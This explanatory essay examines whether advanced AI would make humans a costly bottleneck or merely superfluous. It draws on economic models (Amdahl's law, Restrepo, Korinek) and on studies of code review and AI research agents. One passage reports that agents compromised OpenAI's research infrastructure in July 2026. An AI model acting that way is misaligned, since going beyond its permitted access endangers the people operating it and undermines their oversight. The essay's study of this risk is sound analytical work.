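# Human disempowerment after advanced AI: are humans a costly bottleneck or merely superfluous?

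## What "bottleneck", "superfluous" and "disempowered" mean

Human disempowerment means that humanity as a whole loses the ability to command resources and influence what happens to it. Writing on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly dealt with abrupt events, such as an AI-enabled attack or a seizure of power by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which AI comes to do nearly all useful work better and more cheaply than people, and human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks step by step without a takeover.

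If machines took over nearly all useful work, people could become either a bottleneck or superfluous. They would be a bottleneck if their involvement held up everything else, and superfluous if production, defence and decisions no longer needed them but went no slower for their presence. Others have a motive to push aside people who are in the way, but it is less clear that people nobody needs give anyone a motive to act. Writers often confuse the two cases, partly because economists and risk researchers use "bottleneck" for different things, and partly because separate complaints about humans are often made together.

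### Delay, upkeep and opportunity cost

The complaints all appear in one 80,000 Hours interview. Rob Wiblin, who works for the careers advice organisation, spoke to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One complaint is about delay. Wiblin pictures offices and factories rebuilt around AI, where involving a person "would slow things down", introduce errors and force the AI systems to wait. Another is about upkeep, the energy, land and goods that a person needs to stay alive at a given standard. Wiblin expects machines to do everything people do for less than it costs to feed a human. Duvenaud later raises a complaint about opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of a resource. He imagines a small group of people living contentedly on an acre of land, and a government that comes to regard this as decadent because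 the same acre and energy could run millions of digital minds.

A person is a bottleneck only if they delay the process they are part of. Suppose an AI system at a bank drafts 1,000 loan decisions an hour, but a human must approve each one before it takes effect, and the approver clears 20 an hour. The bank's output is the smaller of the two rates, 20 an hour, so 980 drafts pile up every hour. An AI system twice as fast would leave output at 20 and add 1,980 drafts to the pile every hour. A second approver would double output to 40, and the bank would need 50 approvers to keep up with the original system.

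Suppose the bank now drops the rule, and output rises to 1,000 decisions an hour. The approver can still read 20 an hour out of interest, but no decision depends on her approval, so she has become superfluous. If the bank then pensions her off, she causes no delay, but she still eats, heats a house and occupies land. Her upkeep therefore remains, as does the opportunity cost of whatever she uses.

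Upkeep and opportunity cost can change independently, though they are easy to confuse because the market price of the land and energy she uses reflects what other people would pay for them. If nobody else has a use for her plot, leaving her on it has no opportunity cost. If a data-centre operator then offers a million dollars a year for the site, she consumes the same amount as before, but leaving her there now costs a million dollars a year in forgone rent.

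The complaints also have different remedies. Changing a rule ends the delay, and the approver loses only her job and her say. Upkeep and opportunity cost fall only if people live on less or if there are fewer people. An argument that goes from slow human approvers to humans losing their homes or their lives therefore needs a further premise about what people consume, with its own evidence.

The jump from 20 to 1,000 slightly overstates the bank's gain, because it counts an unchecked decision as equal to a checked one. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026), Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues for keeping some slow human steps, which she calls "strategic friction". She argues that they draw attention to problems people would otherwise miss and preserve skills that people lose when they stop practising. If she is right, part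 of the delay is useful. How useful it is depends on how many bad loans the approver catches, and that number may fall as the drafts improve.

### Two senses of "bottleneck"

In economics, a bottleneck is work that output cannot keep growing without. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, contrasts it with "supplementary" work, which can stand still while the rest of the economy grows. His candidates for bottlenecks include producing energy, advancing science and feeding people, and he suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists may prove supplementary. A bottleneck need not involve humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that speed up AI research, lists human labour as one possible bottleneck beside data and compute (the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems). Labour becomes a bottleneck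 if AI can help with only some parts of the research process, and extra compute for running AI systems is then worth less.

People earn well when only they can do the bottleneck work. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) uses production functions to describe the economic history of the last few centuries in these terms. Before industrialisation, output was Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. The supply of land was fixed while the population grew, so land was the bottleneck. Pay fell to the subsistence wage (the lowest wage that covers a person's upkeep), and one more worker was, in Korinek's word, "dispensable". In the industrial age, output became Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital such as machinery and buildings. Capital could grow quickly but labour could not, so labour became the bottleneck and its average returns rose to about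 20 times subsistence.

Korinek's last function describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains, together with robots that do physical work. Output is Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is machines that substitute for workers. Adding M to L treats machines as perfect substitutes for labour. Owners can expand M without limit, so labour stops being scarce. The function assumes perfect substitution without showing that it will happen, and anyone who thinks some human work has no machine equivalent will reject that assumption.

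Risk researchers use "bottleneck" to mean an obstacle, a step that humans still perform although a faster substitute exists. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses the word this way when it claims that institutions which treat human judgment as an "expensive bottleneck" will "rationally optimize it away". Kulveit and colleagues express the same idea when they describe future state systems that bypass human input "as a source of error or delay".

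The bank's approver can be a bottleneck in one sense, then in the other, and then superfluous, all while clearing the same 20 decisions an hour. Suppose first that no machine can tell a sound loan from an unsound one. Her judgment is then a bottleneck in the economist's sense, and she can ask for a high salary because the drafts are worthless without her. Then a vendor sells an AI checker that judges loans as well as she does and much faster, but the rule requiring human approval stays in force. She is now a bottleneck in the obstacle sense. When the bank drops the rule, she becomes superfluous.

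She still has leverage while the rule protects her, because output stops if she stays at home. But that leverage now depends on the rule rather than her skill, and it lasts only as long as the people who can repeal the rule choose to keep it, when they would gain 980 an hour by repealing it.

A worker's pay may fall suddenly. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity. Wages in the model stay high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital. Past a threshold of automation, labour and capital become interchangeable at the margin and wages fall steeply, before machines have taken over every task. High pay for human work is therefore weak evidence that people will remain essential, because pay in the model is high right up to the threshold.

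"Superfluous" is also a weaker word than "useless". In Restrepo's model, people still earn positive wages after AGI, because a worker who does something useful saves the compute that would otherwise have done it. But the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work as opposed to capital, shrinks towards zero. Each worker adds a little to such an economy, but output would hardly fall if everybody stopped working.

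### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that institutions have served people because they needed people. They extend the word "alignment", which AI researchers normally apply to individual AI systems, to whole societies. An economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want. People maintain this alignment partly by explicit means such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest comes from institutions' dependence on people, since an economy that runs on human labour and thought has to keep its workers alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up, whatever its rulers think of them.

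The American economy depends heavily on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for each other and buying them with what they earn. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues trace mass education and the spread of political rights partly to that reliance. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that life "can only get so bad when you're needed". Even a totalitarian government, for example, needs human guards, who can refuse an order.

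On this account, AI removes institutions' dependence on people and leaves people with only the explicit means of influence. Those means also weaken once people have no labour to withhold and less money to spend. This could happen without anyone plotting against humanity, and even if every AI system followed its instructions, because each firm or ministry that replaces people has a sensible local reason to do so.

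The thesis is an argument from history and incentives, and nobody has tested it directly. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the role of dependence is hard to recognise because every society has had it. The closest real example they offer is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on taxing its people. Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because a government that lives on oil still has to keep an army and an elite loyal, and both consist of people.

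### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and distinguish a milder degree of disempowerment from a more severe one.

In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, but their share of economic influence declines. They might live on dividends, government transfers or a universal basic income. Suppose total income today is 100 and all of it goes to humans. Later, the economy has grown to 10,000 and humans receive 5%, or 500. At unchanged prices they are five times as rich, but something other than their wishes now directs 95% of economic activity. The political counterpart is a country where elections continue and politicians nominally decide, but AI systems advise on which laws to pass, draft them and carry them out.

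In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. With the same figures, if competition from machines drove up the price of land, food and energy tenfold, an income of 500 would buy only as much of them as 50 buys today. In relation to the state, people are absolutely disempowered when they lose basic freedoms under a government that treats them as threats or inconveniences to manage.

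People disagree about whether relative disempowerment is bad in itself. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose, and they class permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. In its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems run well, and is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

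Being superfluous is different from being disempowered. The pensioned approver is superfluous, but she keeps some power if she owns shares in the bank and can vote on the laws that govern it. A person can also be a bottleneck and still be disempowered. CBS News reports a worry among researchers that people will end up as thoughtless "approvers". An approver who signs whatever the AI system marks as sound can limit output to 20 an hour without influencing what gets approved.

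People can delegate decisions without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. It reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where they have lost that influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as its collective capacity "to set and reset goals". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, treats disempowerment more narrowly, as a matter of whether an individual user still sees reality accurately and acts on their own values. A person can be disempowered in this sense while humanity's position is secure.

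Four views of the outcome recur in the literature. The first is that competition will remove humans from production and decisions because they are slow, and those who insist on a human step will lose to those who don't. The second is that humans will become unnecessary but live well, in an economy rich enough to support them without their work. The third is that machines will eventually outbid humans for land and energy, so that even people who slow nothing down cannot afford to live. The fourth is that humans will stay in control through ownership and politics, because they can own the machines and make the laws without doing the work themselves.

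## The view that humans are removed because they slow production and decisions

On this view, competition pushes humans out because they are slow, even if nobody wants them gone. If one of ten competing banks stops waiting for human approval of loans, it answers applicants in minutes while the others take days. Borrowers move to the fast bank, which spends its profits on more machines, and the other nine either drop their human approvers or shrink. The same thing then happens at the next slow step. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

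### The pressures on firms

Their chapter on the economy lists four pressures, the first of which is competition. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so firms with strict human oversight fall behind and may become uncompetitive. The claim covers authority as well as labour, because a firm that automates the drafting but keeps a manager to sign off is still slower than one that lets AI make the decision.

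AI systems are also easier to scale than human workers. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, run it day and night, and update it quickly, whereas each new human expert needs years of training. To go from 20 human approvals an hour to 40, the bank had to recruit and train a second approver, but it can double the capacity of a machine checker by renting more compute. Investors therefore prefer firms that can grow without hiring.

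Kulveit and colleagues also point to gaps in governance. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while using AI systems carries few equivalent costs. This makes people more expensive, so it would push firms towards AI even if both worked at the same pace. Legislators could narrow the difference in cost by taxing AI work or taxing human work less, which makes this pressure easier to relieve than the others.

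The last pressure is that people stop investing in human skills. Once students and employers expect machines to take over a task, they stop paying for training in it, possibly years before any machine can do it. With fewer trained loan officers, for example, human approvals get slower and worse, which strengthens the case for dropping human approval. A bank that later regretted dropping it might find no trained officers to hire.

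Kulveit and colleagues doubt that firms could delegate the work and successfully keep people to watch over it, because AI labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Speed alone does not necessarily prevent oversight, since people can set limits in advance and check samples afterwards. Firms can handle a large volume of work by paying for more reviewers, as when the bank needed 50 approvers to keep up. Complexity is the more serious difficulty, because more reviewers would not help if no human can tell whether a plan is sound. Kulveit and colleagues offer no measurements here, so their claim is a forecast.

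### Why the pressure grows as machines improve

Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers have used since 1967, shows how much a slow step costs. Let h be the share of the original working time that stays with humans, and let k be the number of times faster that machines do the rest. The speed-up of the whole job is then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is human review, so h = 0.1. Machines that work twice as fast cut the other nine hours to four and a half, so the job takes five and a half hours. If a machine also does the review at that speed, the job takes five hours, so removing the human increases the firm's speed by 10%. Machines that work 100 times as fast cut the nine hours to 5.4 minutes, but the firm still waits an hour for the reviewer, so the job takes about 65 minutes. If a machine also does the review at that speed, the job takes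 six minutes, so removing the human makes the firm about 11 times as fast.

| Machine speed (k) | Speed-up with human review | Speed-up without it | Gain from removing the human | Human share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 times | 18% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 times | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 100.9 times | 99% |

In general, removing the human multiplies speed by 1 + h(k − 1), which grows without limit as k rises. With the human in place, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, or ten in this example, however fast the machines become. A firm that keeps its reviewers while machines are slow gives up very little, so its behaviour now is weak evidence of what it will do once they are faster.

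The formula describes how long one job takes, but some firms need volume more than speed. A firm with many jobs in its queue can hire more reviewers, so that the human step adds expense without reducing output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, mentions a related counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which suggests that people with faster tools may take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. The pressure to remove people should therefore be greatest where the first to finish gains the most, as in financial trading, and smallest where customers are content to wait.

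Adding machines also speeds up work less than the formula allows. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as the teams grew. Even when the work divided easily, the speed-ups fell well short of Amdahl's limit. A hundred AI agents therefore give a k below 100, and removing the reviewer speeds up the work by less than it would if k were 100.

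A more basic problem is that the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason a person still does a step. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, the human share, h, is the part of a task that is new to the AI and needs human thought. The limit of 1/h is a reason to pay the person who does that part well until a machine can match her, and only then a reason to remove her.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency from capability in a model of AI research. Better efficiency gets more research out of each unit of compute, while better capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in the model are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others, so efficiency alone makes the remaining human work more valuable. The case for removing humans therefore depends on capability, and whether machines can already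 replace human judgment is an empirical question.

### Human review in software development

Most of the evidence comes from software, where AI tools are widely used and nearly every step leaves a dated record. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between developers who see human review as what keeps AI from delivering the promised productivity and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, instructs AI agents that "code must not be reviewed by humans."

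The most detailed case is a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it adds the changes to the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools. To account for company-wide trends, they also compared these developers with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

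Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's contribution is more cautious, an increase of about 1.5 times. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, because there were also more active developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

The company closed most of that gap with AI review tools. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

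The company became faster by sending a smaller share of its changes through written human review, which had itself become slower. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of waiting times, the time within which nine in ten merged pull requests went through. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

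This is good evidence that some human review had become an obstacle. The company used a faster substitute, and rough measures of quality did not worsen. Pull requests that undo earlier changes fell slightly as a share of the total, and developers did not put disproportionate effort into bug fixes after merging AI-written code. But these measures do not capture defects that surface later, service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but say they cannot rule out slower damage. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it was keen on AI and did not limit developers' spending on the tools.

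If volume tripled while the human-reviewed share fell from 89% to 68%, people at the company reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. A target set by the company's leaders, rather than competition, led to a larger share of the work bypassing human review, even as the total amount of human review grew.

### From written code to finished software

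A pull request needs further work before it becomes a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers in a same-year comparison group might have been using AI without the researchers knowing. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that complete whole tasks alone. Together they raised commits (saved sets of related changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the numbered versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

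Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage below with further effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the inputs combine only in fixed proportions, and above 1 plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and found σ of about 0.25, so extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

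The model also puts a limit on what unlimited code could achieve. If human effort stays fixed, an infinite supply from one stage multiplies output at the next by

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its supply from below rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues put θ at about 0.75, which gives 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. So even infinitely many lines of code would raise output at the next stage by 59%. Five stages separate lines of code from releases in their scheme, and passing the gain through all five leaves an increase of about 9%. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, in fact raised releases by about 10%.

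These results suggest that human work was still essential, but the model partly assumes this. In the model, AI output has no value until a human has reviewed it, except in the limiting case where automation is complete and needs no review. If every firm pointlessly required a manager to approve each release, code would pile up in the same way and the estimated σ would also be low. The study shows that later stages held back the gains from earlier ones, but it cannot show how much of the human work at those stages a machine could have done.

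The stage that limits output is also changing. Agents that work alone increased the number of pull requests far more than the model fitted to autocomplete data would predict, apparently because they open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between how much software is written and how much is released to narrow as tools take over later stages.

Customers may cause some of the delay. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people lack the time to discover them. If people lack the time, a firm gains little by dismissing its human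 reviewers.

### Agents in AI research

An AI company has as strong a motive as anyone to remove slow steps from its own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

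Researchers presumably stepped in because an agent had gone wrong or needed direction, rather than to satisfy a rule. If so, their interventions were bottleneck work in the economist's sense, and the tasks might have failed without them. But the count doesn't measure how much work this was, since a ten-second correction counts the same as an hour of repair. Many of the successful tasks needed no help. OpenAI also sells these agents, took the measurements itself and excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain.

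The division of labour inside OpenAI fits Amdahl's law. Agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what they produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become important bottlenecks, along with compute. People still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People may make some of these decisions because agents would make them badly, and others because OpenAI does not want to give them up. Only the second kind would come under pressure as agents improve.

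### When a slow step is worth its delay

A review step pays for itself if it prevents errors that cost more than the delay. Suppose each sound loan earns a bank $500, each bad one loses $20,000, and a human approver checks 20 proposed loans an hour and catches every bad one. If 2% of proposed loans are bad, an unchecked loan earns $90 on average, so a bank that approves 1,000 an hour without review makes $90,000 an hour, while a bank that waits for its approver makes $9,800. If 3% are bad, an unchecked loan loses $115 on average, so the bank without review loses $115,000 an hour, while the bank with the approver still makes $9,700.

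At 3%, competition would eliminate the banks that dropped their approvers. But the break-even point is near 2.4%, so a small improvement in the drafts would give those banks the advantage. Review therefore protects approvers' jobs only until machines make fewer mistakes, and only if banks suffer for their mistakes reasonably soon. If bad loans take five years to default, or if taxpayers cover the losses, banks without approvers will look like better businesses for long enough to drive out their careful rivals.

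Firms can have people review some decisions and not others. The bank could keep its approver for large loans and let small ones through without review, and He and colleagues recommend that software firms decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Competition among sensible firms would probably leave people at the steps where mistakes are most expensive. Their role would be smaller than it is now, but more important than approving everything.

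Some evidence suggests that a company in a race will accept delay. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. In August it placed extra security restrictions on Astra, its most capable system. The computing allocated to training models of that class fell by a further 59.2% over the following week, but within days other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost.

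Law can remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A bank that keeps a human approving loans loses customers only because its rivals are free not to. If every bank must have a human approve each loan, none of them can gain by going faster, though whether voters and courts would uphold such a rule is a political question. OpenAI argues for a legal requirement that would bind all AI companies, including itself, though it would only require them to track publicly how far AI has taken over AI research.

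A country that requires human review is slower than one that does not by a factor of 1 + h(k − 1), which grows as machines improve. Pressure to repeal the rule or move the work abroad would grow with it. Lawmakers can also require a reviewer's signature much more easily than a reviewer's attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, which would satisfy most rules that require human sign-off.

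Even where competition removes people, it removes them only from the process. All of the gain in Amdahl's formula comes from no longer waiting for the human, so the bank would not process loans any faster if its former approver lost her house. How badly she fares depends on whether she has another income.

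## The view that humans become unnecessary but can still live well

On this view, the bank's former approver keeps her house because the economy that no longer needs her is rich enough to support her. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo models such an economy, in which machines take over all the work that growth depends on, yet workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in a world without computers. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

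### The two premises

Restrepo assumes that machines will be able to do every kind of valuable work at a finite cost in compute. Let α be the amount of compute that replaces one hour of human work of a particular kind. If no machine can do the work at all, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes every α finite. The amount of work done, X, is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is hours of human work and Q is the compute that goes into the same task. If an hour of loan approval takes 5 units of compute, ten hours from a human approver and 50 units of compute together supply 20 hours of approval.

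AGI makes it possible to automate everything in the model, but not always worthwhile, because some work takes a finite but very large amount of compute to automate. Restrepo extends this to work that seems to need a human. He imagines an AI therapist as good as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired, and asks whether anybody would still insist on a human. He argues that enough extra compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks in warmth, so such work has a high but finite α. For physical work, he counts the energy that runs the machines as part of the compute.

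His other premise is that the total supply of compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. The world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007. Restrepo puts current capacity at 10²¹, citing a 2023 estimate, and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the very long run.

### Why machines take over the bottlenecks

Restrepo defines a kind of work as a bottleneck, in the economist's sense, if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. He suggests that customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary, because people would regret having less of them but wouldn't see it as a crisis. These examples are illustrations, since what counts as a bottleneck depends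 on what people in the future want.

Suppose that only people grow food, while machines do everything else. As compute grows each year, machines produce more of everything else, but the food supply stays the same. An additional unit of food therefore becomes more valuable, and so does an hour of farm work. But a machine can replace that hour using a fixed amount of compute, α units. Eventually the hour costs more than the compute, and farms switch to machines. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck. It doesn't apply to supplementary work, because the value of that work may never rise enough to justify the compute.

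A standard objection from economists to predictions of this kind is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the weaker country can specialise in whatever it is least bad at. People might likewise keep some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to machines. Restrepo replies that the principle does not require both countries to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its own costs determine the prices at which the small country trades. Similarly, people can still do bottleneck work alongside machines, but they can no longer charge a premium for being the only ones who can do it.

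Restrepo raises only as an "intriguing possibility" that most human work will never be automated because it isn't important enough, but Fortune (2026) presented this as the paper's argument. He explains that such work stays human because many people are available to do it, so it pays too little to justify using scarce compute.

### What people earn

Before AGI, compute and labour might be multiplied together to give output, as in Y = √(Q × L), where Y is output, Q is compute and L is labour. Without workers, output is zero however much compute there is. Restrepo shows that once the bottlenecks are automated, compute and labour are added instead.

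The simplest case is an economy in which every kind of work is a bottleneck, so that machines do some of each. An hour of human work at a task then has the same effect as α extra units of compute, because it frees that much compute for use elsewhere. The economy can therefore treat people and computers as a single pool. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Output is then proportional to the size of the pool:

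Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the total supply of compute, H is the amount of compute that would replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People contribute most by doing the task that would take a machine the most compute, so H measures the compute needed to replace them at that task. Supplementary work that stays entirely human adds a separate term to the equation, but this term is always smaller than what the compute needed to replace that work could produce, because firms would otherwise automate it.

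A competitive employer pays a worker the value of the output it would lose without her. This equals the compute she saves times A, the value each unit of compute can produce elsewhere. If replacing the approver takes 5 units of compute an hour and each unit can produce $2 worth of goods, she earns $10 an hour. She cannot get more, because the bank would rent the compute instead, and the bank has no reason to replace her if she accepts slightly less.

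Suppose that human work is worth 100 units of compute in total, and that each unit produces one unit of output.

| Compute from machines | Total output | Total wages | Labour share | Fall in output if everyone stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

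Wages are the same in every row, so workers become superfluous without becoming poorer. The labour share falls because all additional output comes from additional compute, whose owners receive the income. People might still live well because raising workers' income would take a smaller share of the owners' earnings as compute grows. Doubling workers' income would take everything the owners earn when machines supply 100 units, but only 1% when they supply 10,000. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns, though either depends on who owns the compute and who makes the laws.

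On Restrepo's figures, the world has not yet reached the first row. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second, so eight billion brains can perform 80,000 to 8 million times as many as the computers he counts. If computers reached 10⁵⁴ calculations per second, the labour share would be below one part in 10²⁶. The comparison assumes that replacing a person takes as much calculation as a brain performs. Better algorithms could need far less, and the stock of computers has grown since 2023.

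*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses Restrepo's paper through a common metaphor in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. A being with better things to do might still trade with ants, because any work they did for it would save it time. Opportunity cost helps people here, since compute that replaces a worker cannot do something else. But it guarantees only that the worker's wage is above zero. If a twentieth of a unit of compute could replace an hour of the approver's work, she would earn ten cents for that hour, which would not cover her upkeep.

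### Whether workers gain from the transition

Restrepo argues separately that workers as a group do not lose. Suppose a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced everything the old way. With constant returns to scale, the group would produce as much per head as workers did before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to the group's wages. A competitive economy already arranges production as efficiently as possible, so the move cannot raise total output. Those wages must therefore have been at least as high as the value of what the group would produce in the zone.

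This result is weaker than it first appears because the comparison is with a world that has no compute at all. Suppose 100 people produce output from two kinds of work, farming and generating power, and output is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. Without machines, 50 people do each, output is 50, and workers receive all of it. If we add 10,000 units of compute, each of which can replace one person in generating power but cannot farm, all 100 people move to farming. Output rises to √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000, and workers earn half of it, 500. If machines can then farm as well, again at one unit of compute per person, output rises to 5,050, but total wages fall back to 50.

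Restrepo's result holds in this example because workers end up no worse off than they were without machines, but they earn 90% less than they did when machines could do only half the work. If farming took four units of compute per person instead of one, total wages would settle at 100, still far below 500. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection in general terms. They call it "unclear" whether workers would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the tasks in which workers were most expert.

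How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate the least demanding tasks first and workers move gradually to others. Pay for a particular skill may dip for a while, but total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are needed, firms automate each task as soon as somebody finds an algorithm for it. The approver might then earn a high salary until an AI checker works, and afterwards only the price of the small amount of compute it uses. *We Won't be Missed* treats these as extremes, and a real transition would probably mix them.

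The steep fall in wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* also depends on the pace of investment. Wages keep rising as long as the gains from new capital and higher productivity outweigh the loss of tasks to machines.

The no-AGI zone would also have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to help expand their supply.

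### Not being missed

Restrepo takes comfort from the result that hospitality, live performance and other sociable work could continue much as before. Human skills still have value, and average wages are higher than before AGI if compute and skill are the only scarce resources. But he also finds the results uncomfortable, because work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of all people stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, whereas "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." In the table's case with 10,000 units of compute, output would fall by about 0.5% if half of all workers left.

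Population matters just as little for technological progress. In the growth theory that Restrepo builds on, new ideas get harder to find, so sustained progress requires ever more researchers and therefore a growing population. If machines can do all scientific work, compute takes the place of researchers. Output then grows at the rate

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15% a year, even if the population is shrinking.

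Unneeded work may still matter to the person doing it. Thompson and colleagues point out that the model leaves out fulfilment through work. As people's basic needs are met, some choose jobs that let them be creative or keep learning, and full automation would work against them unless AI offered a substitute. In Restrepo's model, people can go on working. But in an economy with 10,000 units of compute, a nurse or a teacher would know that a machine could take over her job at modest cost and that her wage was a negligible part of national income. His equations do not include people's sense of purpose, so they cannot show whether she would mind.

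### If some work stays human

The labour share would not tend to zero if growth needed something that only people could supply. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. No amount of compute seems able to replace that. But sport is probably supplementary, since an economy can keep growing with a fixed number of footballers. Thompson and colleagues show that full automation of growth requires less than Restrepo assumes. If output can grow without limit by expanding only tasks that machines can do, people become superfluous to growth even though machines cannot do everything.

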